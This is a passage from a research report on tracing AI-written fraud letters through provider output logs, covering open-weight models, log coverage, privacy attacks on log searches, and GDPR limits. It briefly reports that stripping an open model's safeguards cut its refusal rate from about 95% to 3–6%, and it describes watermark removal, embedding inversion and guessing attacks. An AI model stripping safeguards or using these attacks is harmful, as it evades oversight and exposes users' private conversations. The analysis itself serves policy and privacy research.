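Customer-held logs also make it harder to find the right record. The bank has only the letter. Normally the provider would search all its customers' outputs at once and trace the letter to the correspondence firm's key. If each customer holds its own log, the provider has no central store to search, and the bank does not know which of thousands of companies to ask, even if one of them has the complete record.

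An alert held by the provider would help a little. Under OpenAI's design, the provider would learn that the firm's account had triggered an alert, along with its category and severity. If the provider kept that signal, the firm could not later deny the alert, even if the firm had deleted the letter.

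## Outputs that no provider has logged

Suppose the fraudster had downloaded an open-weight model and used it to write the bank's letter on a home computer. The prompt and the letter would then exist only on that computer, where the fraudster could delete them. The downloaded copy sends nothing to the company that published the weights. If the bank asked every AI provider to search its log, none would find the letter.

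Watermarks have the same gap. The pattern is added by the software that chooses each token, not by the weights, so anyone who runs an open model can leave it out, as Krishna and colleagues point out. A developer could try to train the pattern into the weights, but users can change those too, and removing a trained-in watermark may be no harder than removing a model's safeguards. Bot Mutiny's *Airbnb, DoorDash, Cursor Use Chinese AI, House Says* (2026), a blog post about a US congressional report, puts the cost of removing most of one Chinese model's safeguards at about $4,400. This cut the model's refusal rate from roughly 95% to between 3% and 6%.

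That leaves statistical detectors, which missed the most text in the paraphrasing tests.

### Rented models and local models

Many people use open-weight models through a hosting company, which runs them on its own servers and answers requests over an API, much as OpenAI does with its closed models. Whether a provider can log the outputs therefore depends on who runs the model, not on whether the weights are public.

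| Arrangement | Who could log the letter |
|---|---|
| Closed model from its developer | The developer and any deployer |
| Open-weight model through a host's API | The host and any deployer |
| Open-weight model on rented computers | The customer; the host knows who pays but doesn't normally see the text |
| Open-weight model on the user's own hardware | Only the user |

According to Bot Mutiny, Airbnb runs customised versions of Alibaba's open model Qwen, including an assistant that handles about 80,000 customer interactions a day, on a US service provider's servers. Airbnb can log those conversations, and the service provider may be able to as well, depending on the arrangement, but Alibaba doesn't need to be involved.

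### How much use goes to open-weight models

Open-weight models now handle a large share of measurable traffic. Vercel's gateway passes requests from developers' software to many models. *Open weight models process majority of AI tokens for the first time* (Kitson, 2026) reports that open-weight models processed 56% of the gateway's tokens in August 2026, up from 13% in April, but accounted for only 14% of spending. On OpenRouter, a similar service, eight of the ten most used models that month had open weights, according to Mozilla's *The State of Open Source AI* (2026). One hosting company, Fireworks, processes more than 40 trillion tokens a day. *Are Open Models Catching Up?* (Cloutier, Kan and colleagues, 2026) notes that this is twice what OpenAI's API handled at the end of March.

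However, all of these tokens passed through the servers of a company that could have logged them. The figures leave out models running on private hardware, because nobody can count that use.

Download counts are a poor measure of how much open models are used, because one downloaded copy may answer millions of requests and another may never run. Fedasiuk (2026) reports in *China's AI Is Spreading Fast. Here's How to Stop the Security Risks* that the Qwen family has more than 700 million downloads. Lambert (2026), in *How big is the open model economy today?*, calls all existing measures of open-model adoption "incredibly imprecise". The share of AI text that people generate on their own machines is unknown.

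A US House investigation had the same difficulty when it looked at companies. In November 2026 the House Homeland Security Committee (2026) and the Select Committee on the Chinese Communist Party published a joint report on American firms that use Chinese open-weight models. They found that these models are widely used but that much of this use is "hard to track", because a company can download a model, adapt it, rename it and build it into a product that doesn't disclose its origin. For example, Anysphere built the main model in its Cursor coding tool on one from the Chinese company Moonshot AI. According to Bot Mutiny, this became public only after an independent developer identified the underlying model. DoorDash told the committees that it had made more than trivial use of 25 Chinese model families.

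The two chairmen are worried about dependence on China, not about tracing texts. But their findings also matter to the bank, because nobody has a list of the companies that might have produced its letter. The right company might well have a log if the bank could find it, since businesses often keep records of their own products.

### How far open models trail the closed ones

An offender who switches to an open-weight model gives up some capability. *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (Raschka, 2026) measures the gap as the number of days since a publicly available closed model first reached the open model's benchmark score. Two other measurements cover hacking skills. *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* (UK AI Security Institute) used short tasks and longer simulated attacks on company networks, and *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber*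 (Barry) used an index from the research group Epoch AI.

| What the test measures | Open model | Behind closed models by |
|---|---|---|
| General ability, 3 December 2026 | Kimi K3.1 Pro (best overall) | 93 days |
| General ability, 3 December 2026 | Amazon Ergo (best American) | 177 days |
| Short hacking tasks, AISI, mid-2026 | GLM-5.2 | 4 months |
| Simulated network attacks, AISI, mid-2026 | GLM-5.2 | Just under 7 months |
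| Hacking index, Epoch AI | GLM-5.3 | 6 to 7 months |

The lag grows between releases. Kimi K3.1 Pro was 64 days behind when its weights came out on 4 November and 93 days behind a month later, because no better open model had appeared. Over a longer period, the lag in hacking has shrunk from the 6 to 10 months that AISI measured for open models released between January and September 2025.

These scores are for the best open models, which need more hardware than most people own. In Mozilla's September comparison, the best open model scored three points below the leading closed model on a general index. The best model that fits on a single server scored ten points below the leader, and the best for a single graphics processor scored 23 points below. An offender who runs a model at home to avoid logs therefore loses more capability because of limited hardware than because open models lag behind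 closed ones.

### Misuse with a local model

Cases of fraud or hacking in which the model is known to have run on the offender's own hardware are hard to find. This is only weak evidence that such cases are rare, because much of what the public knows about AI misuse comes from providers who found it in their own logs.

In late September and early October 2026, somebody breached several of South Korea's largest banks. According to the House Homeland Security Committee, public reports describe an attacker using an open-source hacking tool powered by a DeepSeek model. DeepSeek and hosting companies offer its models as a service, and anyone with enough hardware can run the open versions, so the model's name doesn't establish whether a provider has a log of the attack.

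If the model did run locally, the best remaining source would be the attacker's computer. Chat programs and agent tools often save their own history, and police who seize the machine may recover it. But they need to identify a suspect first, which a provider's log could have helped them do.

### Gaps that closed models leave

Closed models also produce text that nobody can trace. The log may have expired, or the customer may have a contract for zero data retention. Even if a record exists, the bank may ask the wrong company, because each provider can search only its own outputs.

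Resellers cause a different problem, because the provider's log identifies only the reseller, as with the correspondence firm. The House committees say Chinese developers used networks of proxies and fraudulent accounts to collect outputs from American models. A fraudster who bought access through such a network would be hard to identify even if the search found the output.

Someone who stole a closed model's weights could run it in private like an open one. A host can log a fine-tuned model, one trained further on new examples, as easily as a standard one. Fine-tuning only makes the model harder to recognise if it then runs elsewhere.

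The fraudster could also combine the two kinds of model, using a strong closed model to write the letter and a small local one to reword it. Krishna and colleagues expect sophisticated offenders to do this, because a rewrite by a commercial chatbot might carry that chatbot's watermark. A commercial rewrite would also leave an exact copy of the final letter in the chatbot's log. With a local rewriter, only the original is logged, so the search has to match the reworded letter to it.

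### Estimating how much the logs cover

Multiplying three shares gives a rough estimate of how many harmful texts a search could trace:

$$C = L \times S \times D$$

$L$ is the share of texts that came from providers who log, $S$ is the share of those texts whose records still exist, and $D$ is the share of texts with surviving records that the search finds. Nobody has measured $L$ or $S$ for harmful texts, so the table uses invented values to illustrate the arithmetic.

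| Case | Calculation | Texts traced |
|---|---|---|
| Starting values | 0.6 × 0.5 × 0.8 | 24% |
| The search finds everything in the log | 0.6 × 0.5 × 1 | 30% |
| Every text comes from a provider that logs | 1 × 0.5 × 0.8 | 40% |
| No record expires | 0.6 × 1 × 0.8 | 48% |

With these values, perfecting the search would help least, because the search is already the strongest of the three. The published experiments measure only $D$. A provider that wants to trace more texts might gain more by keeping its logs longer.

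The result also holds only if the bank asks every provider. Suppose three providers account for 25%, 20% and 15% of harmful texts, making up the 60% in the table. If the bank asks only the largest, coverage falls from 24% to 10%.

### Whether logging only moves offenders elsewhere

According to the displacement argument, logging catches only careless people, because careful ones will switch to open-weight models. AISI notes that once a developer releases a model's weights, it can't withdraw them, and people can run copies on private systems where their use can't be monitored.

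One reply is that many offenders are careless. The next example, again with invented numbers, divides 100 harmful texts between two groups.

| | Careless offenders | Careful offenders |
|---|---|---|
| Texts | 70 | 30 |
| From providers that log | 80% | 10% |
| Still stored | 50% | 50% |
| Found by the search | 95% | 50% |
| Texts traced | 27 | 1 |

The logs would be useful overall, although they would reveal almost nothing about the careful group. No one knows whether the real split is anything like 70 to 30. OpenAI's report on malware developers who used ordinary ChatGPT accounts shows that some offenders are careless, but a provider can't tell from its logs how many others never used its service.

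The most capable models are closed, which matters more for hacking, where a better model can complete attacks that a weaker one can't, than for the bank's letter, which models from several years ago could have written just as convincingly. But the advantage lasts only months. In September 2026, according to the House Homeland Security Committee, an American AI developer reported that the newest open-weight model from the Chinese company Zhipu could build complete exploits about as well as Mythos Preview. Five months earlier, Mythos Preview had been too dangerous for general release. AISI treats the lag as time for defenders to prepare, using the best closed models before others get similar abilities without the safeguards.

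Open models also attract offenders because they are cheaper, whether or not those offenders care about logs. AISI estimated that one long simulated attack cost about $85 with Claude Opus 4.5 or 4.6, $46 with GLM-5.2 and $1.19 with DeepSeek V4-Pro. These estimates use the prices of the developers' own online services, and an offender who uses those services sends every prompt to a company that could log it. To avoid that company, the offender would have to buy hardware or settle for a smaller model.

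Displacement to local models is therefore a strong reason not to rely on logs to trace careful fraudsters, but a weaker reason not to keep logs at all. Moving to a local model still takes money or effort, or leaves offenders with a less capable model, and those who don't move remain traceable.

### One query to several providers

With a joint search, the bank would not have to guess which company to ask. It would submit the letter once, and a central service would forward it to every participating provider. Each provider would search its own log and return a score, so none would have to share its log. No such service appears to exist for text, and no provider is known to let outsiders search even its own log.

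If all the providers use the same encoder and their scores are comparable, their highest score is the one a search of a single merged log would give. The test in which Krishna and colleagues pooled three models' outputs therefore shows on a small scale how searching across providers might perform. Pooling made BM25 only slightly worse on answers to questions, but its performance dropped much more for one model on encyclopedia text.

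False matches also add up across providers, as they do across the pieces of a split text. If ten providers each have a false positive rate of 1% and their errors are independent, the chance of at least one false match is about 10%. To keep the total at 1%, each provider would need a rate of about 0.1%, which would require a stricter threshold that misses more rewritten text.

A joint search would also show every participant a letter that the bank might prefer to keep private. Online platforms already share lists of hashes, which are codes that identify known abusive images, but the bank would send out a new text for each search. A provider has little reason to join if a match brings it bad publicity or a lawsuit, so a voluntary scheme might lack the companies whose logs matter most.

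### Logging duties for hosts

A requirement that hosting companies keep outputs would apply to open-weight models that people rent. Suppose that hosts that don't log account for 25 of the 40 percentage points missing from $L$ in the earlier example. If they began to log, $L$ would rise from 0.6 to 0.85 and coverage from 24% to 34%.

Much of this traffic may pass through a fairly small number of companies. Lambert names Baseten, Fireworks and Together AI as the main specialists and thinks large cloud services such as Amazon Bedrock probably also have a major share. These companies could store the outputs without serious difficulty. At 5 terabytes per trillion tokens, 40 trillion tokens a day would take up 200 terabytes daily, so 30 days would fill 250 hard disks of 24 terabytes each.

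A customer could avoid the duty by renting bare computers and installing the model on them, or by choosing a host in a country without such a rule. The duty also would not cover models run on private hardware. And a duty that applied only to hosts of open models would be hard to justify while developers of closed models can offer zero data retention.

*US companies’ use of Chinese open weight AI draws rebuke* (Smalley, 2026) describes a different approach from the House committees, whose recommendations include a standard for documenting where models come from and an "AI bill of materials", a list of the AI components in a product. The bank could use such a list to find out which companies use a particular model, but the list would not contain any of the model's outputs.

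### Recognising the model from its style

If no log exists, an investigator can still try to work out which family of models wrote a text, since models differ in word choice, sentence patterns and formatting. The investigator would train a classifier on texts from known models and apply it to the text in question.

The result would be less certain than a match in a log. A 310-word letter gives the classifier little text to analyze, and the fraudster can ask the model for a different style. Fine-tuning also changes how a model writes. A model trained on another company's outputs may write like that company's models, making the source harder to identify. The House committees say that Chinese developers have collected such outputs from American models on a large scale. Jiang and colleagues had already found that different companies' models often give similar answers.

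A guess about the model family could still help the bank decide whom to ask first. If the letter looks like Claude's writing, Anthropic's log is a sensible place to start. If it looks like Qwen's, the bank could ask the companies that host Qwen, but the fraudster may have used a downloaded copy instead.

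## Searching logs without exposing users

A log that can trace the bank's letter also contains the conversations of millions of people who have done nothing wrong. OpenAI's *Fighting the New York Times' invasion of user privacy* (2025) lists what ChatGPT users entrust to the company, including sensitive conversations, files, credentials and payment information. Removing names doesn't always make people anonymous. If a nurse at a small clinic describes a quarrel with a manager, colleagues could recognise both.

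A break-in or a mistake can expose all of a provider's stored logs at once. In January 2025 the security company Wiz found a DeepSeek database that anyone on the internet could open without a password. It held more than a million log entries, including chat histories and secret keys. A short retention period limits the damage because older logs have already been deleted.

Staff and contractors can also read conversations. *Inside 'Project Lily'* (Cox, 2026) reported that OpenAI was hiring hundreds of contractors to read real ChatGPT prompts, sometimes with the whole conversation, and rate the chatbot's replies. The contractors don't see usernames. OpenAI says it tries to remove personal information first but acknowledges that sensitive details can get through. Its page about its personal information filter warns that the filter can miss uncommon identifiers. *Hundreds of contractors are reportedly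 reading real ChatGPT conversations* (Constantin, 2026) says reviewers can also see a summary of what ChatGPT remembers about the user, which sometimes suggests where the person lives.

Project Lily was meant to improve ChatGPT, not to trace misuse, but an employee investigating a match would read the same kind of material, possibly with the account name attached. Anthropic told Cox that it also uses human reviewers, and Constantin adds that it does so only for users who switch the setting on. Meta told Fortune (2025) that contractors on some projects may see certain personal information. Law360's *OpenAI Users Say 'Strangers' Review Millions Of Private Chats* reports a proposed class action by two ChatGPT users, who allege that OpenAI misled them about how private their conversations are.

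### Guessing at somebody else's conversation

A search can reveal private information even if it never displays a stored text. Suppose an employer suspects that an engineer used a chatbot to write an anonymous complaint to a regulator. The employer writes its best guess at the complaint, submits it as a candidate text, and gets a match. The search doesn't name anyone, but if only one engineer knew about the problem, the employer can infer who wrote the complaint.

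The employer can then fill in details. Suppose the complaint mentions a machine part, a site and a date, and the employer can think of 20 possibilities for each. That makes 8,000 combinations. But if each correct detail raises the score that the search returns, the employer can test one detail at a time and needs at most 60 queries.

Hiding the score slows this down but doesn't prevent it. Once a candidate text gets a yes, the employer can replace its words with nonsense, one by one, until the answer changes to no. The text is then just below the threshold, so correctly guessing another word can change the answer back to yes.

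The hard part is getting the first yes, because the employer has to submit something close to a text it has never seen. It could have a model write guesses, since models often give similar answers to similar requests. If it used the same provider's model, though, its own request would enter the log and produce a false match. An open-weight model run on its own computers would avoid this.

No one appears to have published a test of this attack on an output log. The closest experiment is in *The Early Bird Catches the Leak* (Song, Pang and colleagues, 2024), which studied a semantic cache, a store of recent answers that a service reuses when somebody asks a similar question. A reused answer arrives faster, so an attacker can submit a guess and time the reply to find out whether another user has asked about the same thing. One attempt distinguished reused answers from new ones with 81.4% accuracy,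 and five attempts with 95.4%. A log search would make the attack easier in one respect, because it reports matches directly and the attacker doesn't have to time replies.

The attack relies on the search returning near matches, which it must do to find rewritten text. If the search returned only exact copies, the employer would have to guess every word, but the search would also miss a fraudster's text if a single word had been changed.

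### Limiting who can search and what they learn

Krishna and colleagues recognised that a search service partly exposes every user's text, and suggested several protections. The table lists the main ones and their drawbacks.

| Protection | What it prevents | What it costs or leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| Yes-or-no answers | Reading other people's text; quick guessing from scores | The searcher can't check the date, the prompt or other close matches |
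| Vetted users | Guessing by strangers | People who want to clear their own names may not qualify; a vetted employer can still abuse the search |
| Query limits | Long series of guesses | Searching for each sentence of a letter separately may take 15 queries |
| Deleting names and other personal details | Some identification by staff or thieves | Filters miss details, and the search loses distinctive words |

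A query limit works best with a short retention period. At five queries a day, the employer could make its 60 guesses in 12 days. At one a day, a 30-day log would delete the complaint before the employer finished. Krishna and colleagues suggest a limit per internet address, but an attacker can use many addresses, so a limit per vetted organisation would be harder to evade.

Deleting names interferes with the search more directly, because a privacy filter removes the names and numbers that BM25 uses to find rewritten text. The provider could run the candidate text through the same filter, but then two letters that differ only in their names would look identical.

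The provider might also try to recognise suspicious queries. *Five Queries Are Enough* (Nguyen, Ma and colleagues, 2026) tested this on chatbots that look up answers in a private collection of documents. To find out whether a document they already have is in the collection, the attacker asks five ordinary-looking questions and checks whether the answers contain facts from it. In the best case the attack reached an AUROC of 0.991, so it nearly always ranked a document in the collection above one that was not. GPT-4, used as a filter, caught only about 6% of the attack questions. Another filter caught more but flagged up to 88% of harmless questions. Queries to a log search would look different, but a guessed complaint would be just as hard to tell from a real one.

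Krishna and colleagues also mention differential privacy, a technique that adds randomness so that no single record has much effect on an answer. A setting called $\varepsilon$ limits this effect. Adding or removing one record may change the probability of any answer by a factor of at most $e^{\varepsilon}$. For a search with detection rate $d$ and false positive rate $f$, this roughly means

$$d \le e^{\varepsilon} f \quad\text{and}\quad 1-f \le e^{\varepsilon}(1-d)$$

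Differential privacy hides whether any one record is present, but the search has to reveal this. Achieving the 80.4% detection rate and 1% false positive rate from the test on Wikipedia-style text requires an $\varepsilon$ of at least 4.4 for one query, and every further query weakens the protection. If the provider chose a stricter $\varepsilon$ of 1, a search that found 80% of the matching texts would wrongly flag at least 46% of the others.

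### Storing codes instead of text

A provider could delete the text and keep only fingerprints or embeddings. This would protect users from casual reading, since neither looks like language, but not from someone determined to recover the text.

Hash codes can't be reversed, but anyone who steals them can hash as many guesses as they like and check for matches. To match the code for a whole letter, the thief would have to guess every word, but codes for runs of three words are much weaker. A vocabulary of 20,000 words allows 8 trillion such runs, and a single graphics processor can compute more than a billion codes a second, so the thief could try them all in a little over two hours. Because the runs overlap, the thief could then join "move your savings" with "your savings to" and rebuild most of the text. Mixing a secret key into the codes prevents this unless the thief or an employee gets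 the key.

Embeddings carry less exact information about the wording, but Morris, Kuleshov and colleagues (2023), in *Text Embeddings Reveal (Almost) As Much As Text*, showed that a program can often reconstruct the text from them. Given a stolen embedding $e$ and an encoder $\phi$, the attacker looks for the text $\hat{x}$ whose own embedding is closest to it:

$$\hat{x}=\arg\max_x \cos(\phi(x),e)$$

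Trying every possible text would take far too long, so the program, Vec2Text, improves a guess step by step:

1. The attacker runs millions of public texts through the encoder and trains a model to guess a text from its embedding.
2. This model makes a first guess at the text behind the stolen embedding.
3. The program runs the guess through the encoder and compares the result with the stolen embedding.
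4. A second model uses the difference between the two to write a better guess.
5. The program repeats the last two steps, up to 50 times in these tests, and keeps the guesses that come closest.

Preparing the training data is cheap. At 2023 prices, Morris and colleagues could embed 5 million short documents for $35.

In *How Much Do Modern Embeddings Reveal?*, Elaasar and Lopes (2026) adapted the program to newer commercial encoders. The table combines both sets of results.

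| Encoder | Text | Length | Recovered exactly |
|---|---|---|---|
| GTR-base | Wikipedia | 32 tokens | 92.0% |
| GTR-base | Clinical notes | 32 tokens | 26.0% |
| OpenAI, ada-002 | Web pages | 32 tokens | 60.9% |
| OpenAI, ada-002 | Web pages | About 81 tokens | 8.0% |
| OpenAI, text-embedding-3-small | Health-related prompts | 60–80 characters | 47.4% |
| OpenAI, text-embedding-3-small | General prompts | 60–80 characters | 24.5% |
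| Mistral, mistral-embed | Health-related prompts | 60–80 characters | 31.6% |

The two studies' percentages aren't directly comparable. Elaasar and Lopes allowed only five corrections and followed one guess at a time, so a more patient attacker might recover more. Their health prompts may also have been unusually easy to recover, since many began with stock phrases such as "What are the symptoms of".

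Exact recovery falls quickly with length, and neither study tested anything as long as the bank's letter. But exact recovery is too strict a test of privacy. At 81 tokens, where the program recovered only 8% of texts exactly, its word-overlap score was still 84%. It recovered the patient's full name from 89% of the clinical notes, although it got only 26% of the notes exactly right. (The names were invented, to protect the real patients.)

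*Rethinking the Privacy of Text Embeddings* (2025), a reproducibility study of *Text Embeddings Reveal (Almost) As Much As Text*, obtained similar scores on text like the training data. Raelijohn, Gambs and Rajotte (2026), in *Embedding Inference Attack*, survey later attacks, some of which need no training. All of these attacks require either access to the encoder or some leaked pairs of texts and embeddings. A provider could therefore build its own encoder and keep it secret, but its employees would still have access, and a thief who reached the embeddings might reach the encoder too.

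In one test by Morris and colleagues, adding random noise to the embeddings reduced the quality of the reconstructed text to 13% of its original score, while search quality fell by only 2%. However, the attack they tested was simple and did not account for the noise. *Denoising-Aware Inversion* (2026) describes an attack that first estimates the original embedding and then reconstructs the text.

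An embedding store is not anonymous. Even when a text can't be reconstructed from its embedding, someone with the embedding and the encoder can test unlimited guesses about what it said. To trace a text, the provider also has to keep a link from each embedding to an account.

### Searching without seeing the data

Cryptography and special hardware can limit what each side learns during a search. The bank may not want the provider to see its letter, and the provider must not show the bank other people's conversations. Three methods address different parts of this problem.

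**Private set intersection** lets two parties find the items they have in common without revealing the others. The bank could use it to compare ten-word runs, of which its letter has 301:

1. Both sides turn their runs into codes.
2. The bank scrambles its codes with a secret key and sends them to the provider.
3. The provider scrambles them again with its own key and returns them. It also sends its own codes, scrambled once.
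4. The bank scrambles the provider's codes with its key. The order of scrambling makes no difference, so a run that both sides hold now has the same code in both lists.
5. The bank counts the codes that agree. It can't read the rest.

Like any search by fingerprints, this would miss text that had been thoroughly reworded. The simple version would also require the provider to send a lot of data. If 75 billion outputs a month average 375 words each, they contain about 27 trillion ten-word runs, which at 32 bytes per code comes to about 880 terabytes. More refined versions send much less. In Google's Password Checkup, which launched in 2019 with about 4 billion stolen logins to compare against, the user's browser reveals a small part of a code, and Google returns only the matching slice of the database.

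**Private information retrieval** lets someone fetch a record without revealing which one. It can use homomorphic encryption, which allows a computer to do arithmetic on encrypted numbers. To get the third of four records held by an AI provider, a bank sends encrypted versions of 0, 0, 1 and 0. The provider multiplies each record by its encrypted number and adds the results. The other three records become zero, so the sum is an encrypted copy of the third, which only the bank can decrypt. The provider has to process every record, because skipping one would reveal that the bank didn't want it.

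The same arithmetic can compare embeddings. The bank encrypts the embedding of its letter, the provider multiplies it by the stored embeddings, and the bank decrypts the similarity scores. In 2023, researchers at MIT and UC Berkeley built a web search engine called Tiptoe that works this way. It searched 360 million pages in 2.7 seconds using 45 servers. Each search took as much computing as one processor core does in 145 seconds. If the work grew in proportion to the number of items, searching 75 billion outputs would take one core about eight hours, which a provider could easily spare for an occasional investigation.

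But Tiptoe's results were worse than those of an ordinary search by meaning. It placed the best result at position 7.7 on average, compared with 2.3 for the ordinary search. It also did less well on queries for specific text, such as a street address, and a log search depends on such details. The method also protects the bank more than the provider's users. In the method's basic form, the bank would receive similarity scores for many other people's outputs, and hiding those scores would take further cryptography.

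**Confidential computing** keeps the data encrypted in memory while a processor works on it, so that the people who run the machine can't read it. Remote attestation lets an outsider check which program is running:

1. The processor computes a hash of the search program when it loads.
2. It signs the hash with a key that the manufacturer built into the chip.
3. The outsider verifies the signature and compares the hash with that of a program that experts have inspected.
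4. If both are correct, the outsider releases the key that unlocks the log, and the program can begin to search.

The program can be any ordinary search, including BM25 combined with embeddings, so this is the most practical of the three methods for finding reworded text. The method is also fast. In 2024, researchers at Phala Network measured a slowdown of less than 7% for most language-model queries on Nvidia's H100 processor. A log search might slow down more because it moves far more data into the processor for each calculation.

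The hardware is the weak point. In October 2025, academic researchers published TEE.fail, an attack that uses less than $1,000 of equipment to extract secret keys from Intel and AMD servers. The attacker needs physical access to the machine, which a provider has if it runs its own data centre. Tetali acknowledges that software updates and incidents are also harder to handle. An update changes the program's hash, so someone outside the company has to inspect the new version, and engineers can't simply open the system when something goes wrong.

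| Method | Hides the letter from the provider | Hides other records from the bank | Finds reworded text |
|---|---|---|---|
| Private set intersection | Yes | Yes | Only where runs of words survive |
| Private information retrieval | Yes | Not without further cryptography | Yes, with encrypted embeddings, but less accurately |
| Confidential computing | Yes, if the hardware is secure | Yes, if the program returns only a yes or no | Yes |

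No published system appears to have privately matched reworded texts against tens of billions of outputs. None of the three methods would stop the employer, who learns about the complaint from the answer to a permitted query, so query limits and vetting are still necessary no matter how well the encryption works.

### Counting without tracing

Some questions can be answered without anyone reading individual conversations. Anthropic's Clio, which the company described in December 2024, summarises how people use Claude. A model briefly summarises each conversation, leaving out identifying details. A program groups similar summaries, and a model gives each group a name and description. Clio discards groups with too few conversations or accounts, then checks the remaining descriptions for private details. Clio reconstructed the mix of topics with 94% accuracy in a test on invented conversations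 whose topics the researchers already knew.

This could help answer the bank's question about how often the same thing has happened. If thousands of accounts were requesting letters about "holding accounts", a group with that description might appear. But 40 letters from one account would probably fall below the minimum group size or be merged into a larger group about business correspondence. A summary also lacks the wording the search needs, so the provider couldn't match the letter to it.

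A provider could use both systems, keeping the text for 30 days to allow tracing and the group summaries for years. After 30 days, it could no longer trace a letter but could still tell whether that kind of fraud was becoming more common.

### Who may ask for a name

Encryption can hide the account until the last step of a search, but tracing a text to a person eventually requires identifying them. The search's designers therefore have to decide who may trigger the identification and what they must show first.

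Access can depend on the stage of the inquiry. The bank might first learn only whether the provider has a match. A reviewer at the provider could then compare the letter with the stored output, check the dates and the prompt, and count the other accounts that match almost as closely, without seeing any account names. Somebody else would unlock the account field only if the match held up. OpenAI restricted access this tightly when a court ordered it to keep chats it would otherwise have deleted. According to VentureBeat, it stored them in a separate system that only a small number of legal and security staff could open.

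The stages take time, and the bank has only 13 days before the record expires. The provider can solve this by preserving the record as soon as the search finds it and deciding later whether to disclose the account. Preserving a false match does the user little harm as long as nobody reads it or acts on it.

At the first stage, the most useful requirement may be evidence that the searcher didn't make up the candidate text. The bank can produce a printed letter and the customer who received it, but the employer has only a complaint it wrote itself. The employer could forge a source, but that is riskier than searching for a guess. The requirement also makes searching harder for honest people, because someone has to examine the evidence and a victim may have only a screenshot.

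Unlocking the account should require more evidence, because a mistake at that stage exposes an innocent user. It could require the bank to show that the letter was used to cause or attempt serious harm, and the reviewer to show that the match is long and distinctive. If a life is in danger, the provider may have to act on less evidence and justify the decision afterwards.

The provider's employees could abuse this step too. One safeguard is to encrypt the account names separately and split the key between the provider and an outside body, so that neither can identify a user alone. The provider's software could still suspend an account automatically, using a code number in place of the name. But every legitimate trace would have to wait for both parties, and if either half of the key were lost, the log could no longer be used to identify who made a request.

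The provider should also record the searches, including those that find nothing. An auditor could then notice that one employer had submitted 60 versions of the same complaint.

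## Laws that limit or require the keeping of logs

A provider with users in the European Union needs a legal reason to keep a log. The General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's main privacy law, covers any information about an identifiable person, so it applies to a prompt linked to an account even if the prompt only asks for a recipe. People whom a user writes about also have rights, so the manager in the nurse's story could object to the stored description of their quarrel even without having used the chatbot.

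The GDPR still applies to a log if the provider replaces account names with code numbers but can look up the names. It probably also applies if the provider keeps embeddings instead of text.

### What the GDPR allows

Under the GDPR's principle of purpose limitation, a company must state why it collects data and may not later use the data for an incompatible purpose. A provider that stores chats so that users can reread them can't simply let schools search them to check homework. The principle of data minimisation limits the company to the data it needs for the stated purpose. Tracing an AI-written letter, for example, requires the output and a link to an account, but probably not the user's uploaded photographs.

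Under the GDPR's storage limitation principle, a provider may keep data in identifiable form only for as long as the purpose requires. The GDPR sets no fixed period, so the provider has to choose one and be able to defend it. In 2022 the EU's Court of Justice applied this principle to Digi, a Hungarian internet provider that had copied customer data into a test database after a technical fault. Digi had still not deleted the copy when an ethical hacker got into it more than a year later. The Court held that a company may not keep such a database for longer than the tests and repairs require.

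The company also needs one of six lawful bases for keeping logs. Consent is a poor basis for tracing misuse, because a fraudster can refuse or withdraw it. A contract with the user justifies storing chats that the user wants to see again, but not much more. The bases for emergencies and official tasks rarely fit, and the basis of legal obligation applies only if a law requires the log. The remaining basis is "legitimate interests", which requires the company to have a lawful aim, need the data for it, and check that the rights of the people concerned don't outweigh that aim.

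Catching people who abuse the provider's own service is a recognised aim. The GDPR's introduction mentions fraud prevention, and a 2024 opinion from the European Data Protection Board, which brings together the national regulators, gives developing an AI system to detect fraud as an example. However, in a 2023 case between Meta and Germany's competition authority, the Court of Justice held that a private company can't, in principle, claim a legitimate interest in collecting data to share with the police, because this is unrelated to its business. A provider can therefore make a good case for keeping a short log to enforce its own rules, and for searching that log when a bank complains. It would find it much harder to defend an archive kept in case investigators ask for it.

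Legitimate interests alone don't justify keeping sensitive data, such as information about health, religion, political opinions or sex life. The company also needs something like explicit consent, a connection with a legal claim, or a specific law. In the Meta case, the Court added that when a company collects sensitive and ordinary data together and can't separate them, a single sensitive item brings the whole set under this stricter rule. Chat logs contain many sensitive items, and users can consent for themselves but not for a relative whose illness they describe. The rule on sensitive data may therefore be the weakest point in the legal case for a general log, and a filter for sensitive passages would only partly fix the problem.

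With business products, the customer normally decides what happens to the data, and the provider follows the customer's instructions. But a provider that keeps the customer's text for its own abuse checks becomes responsible for that use and needs its own lawful basis.

### Whether tracing can override a request for deletion

People can ask a company to delete their data, and the company normally has a month to respond. This is a problem for retrieval-based attribution, because in the design by Krishna and colleagues the provider stores every output and searches them for a match. A fraudster who used the AI to write letters and knew about the search would ask for deletion as soon as the letters were printed. The method therefore works against careful people only if the provider can refuse their requests on the grounds that it needs the data to detect AI text.

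If a fraudster asks a provider to delete their outputs, the provider can probably still keep them for a short time. The right to deletion applies in certain situations, for example if the provider no longer needs the data, or if the user objects and the provider has no overriding reason to keep it. Suppose the provider keeps all outputs for 30 days to look for abuse and can justify that period. If the fraudster asks for deletion on day 7, the provider still needs the record. It can also argue that abuse monitoring would be pointless if any abuser could opt out.

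Once the period is over, the provider needs one of the GDPR's exceptions.

| Exception to the right to deletion | Could it cover a log kept to trace misuse? |
|---|---|
| Freedom of expression and information | Hardly, because it mainly protects publishing, and the log is a private store |
| Legal obligation or official task | Only if a law requires the log |
| Public health | No |
| Public-interest archives, research and statistics | Perhaps for a research project with safeguards, but not for routine enforcement |
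| Legal claims | Yes, for records connected with a particular dispute |

The exception for legal claims fits best. When the bank complains on 20 March and the search finds the letter, the provider has a specific reason to keep that record and can refuse to delete it, even if the fraudster asks and the 30 days run out.

Before the complaint, the provider could only say that any record might be useful later. That is true of every record a company holds, so if it were a sufficient reason, storage limitation would have no effect. The GDPR allows an exception where keeping the data is "necessary" for a claim, but very few outputs are likely to be needed for one. Even if a million of ChatGPT's estimated 75 billion monthly outputs ended up in legal disputes, which is surely too high, that would be only 1 in 75,000, and it is hard to call keeping all of them necessary on that basis.

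The GDPR can also help preserve a record. If a company no longer needs someone's personal data but that person needs the data for a legal claim, the person can require the company to store the data without using it for anything else. If a teacher had pasted an essay with a student's name on it into a chatbot, the student could use this rule to save the record that explains the false match. But the student would have to learn about the record before the provider deleted it.

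Regulators have examined chatbots several times but have not settled how long a provider may keep logs to trace misuse. Italy's data protection authority blocked ChatGPT for about a month in 2023, mainly over the legal basis for training, the information given to users and the lack of age checks. In 2024 a task force of European regulators said that OpenAI must clearly tell users if it may train on their prompts. No European regulator appears to have approved or forbidden a searchable log of all outputs.

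### Compulsory logs for high-risk systems

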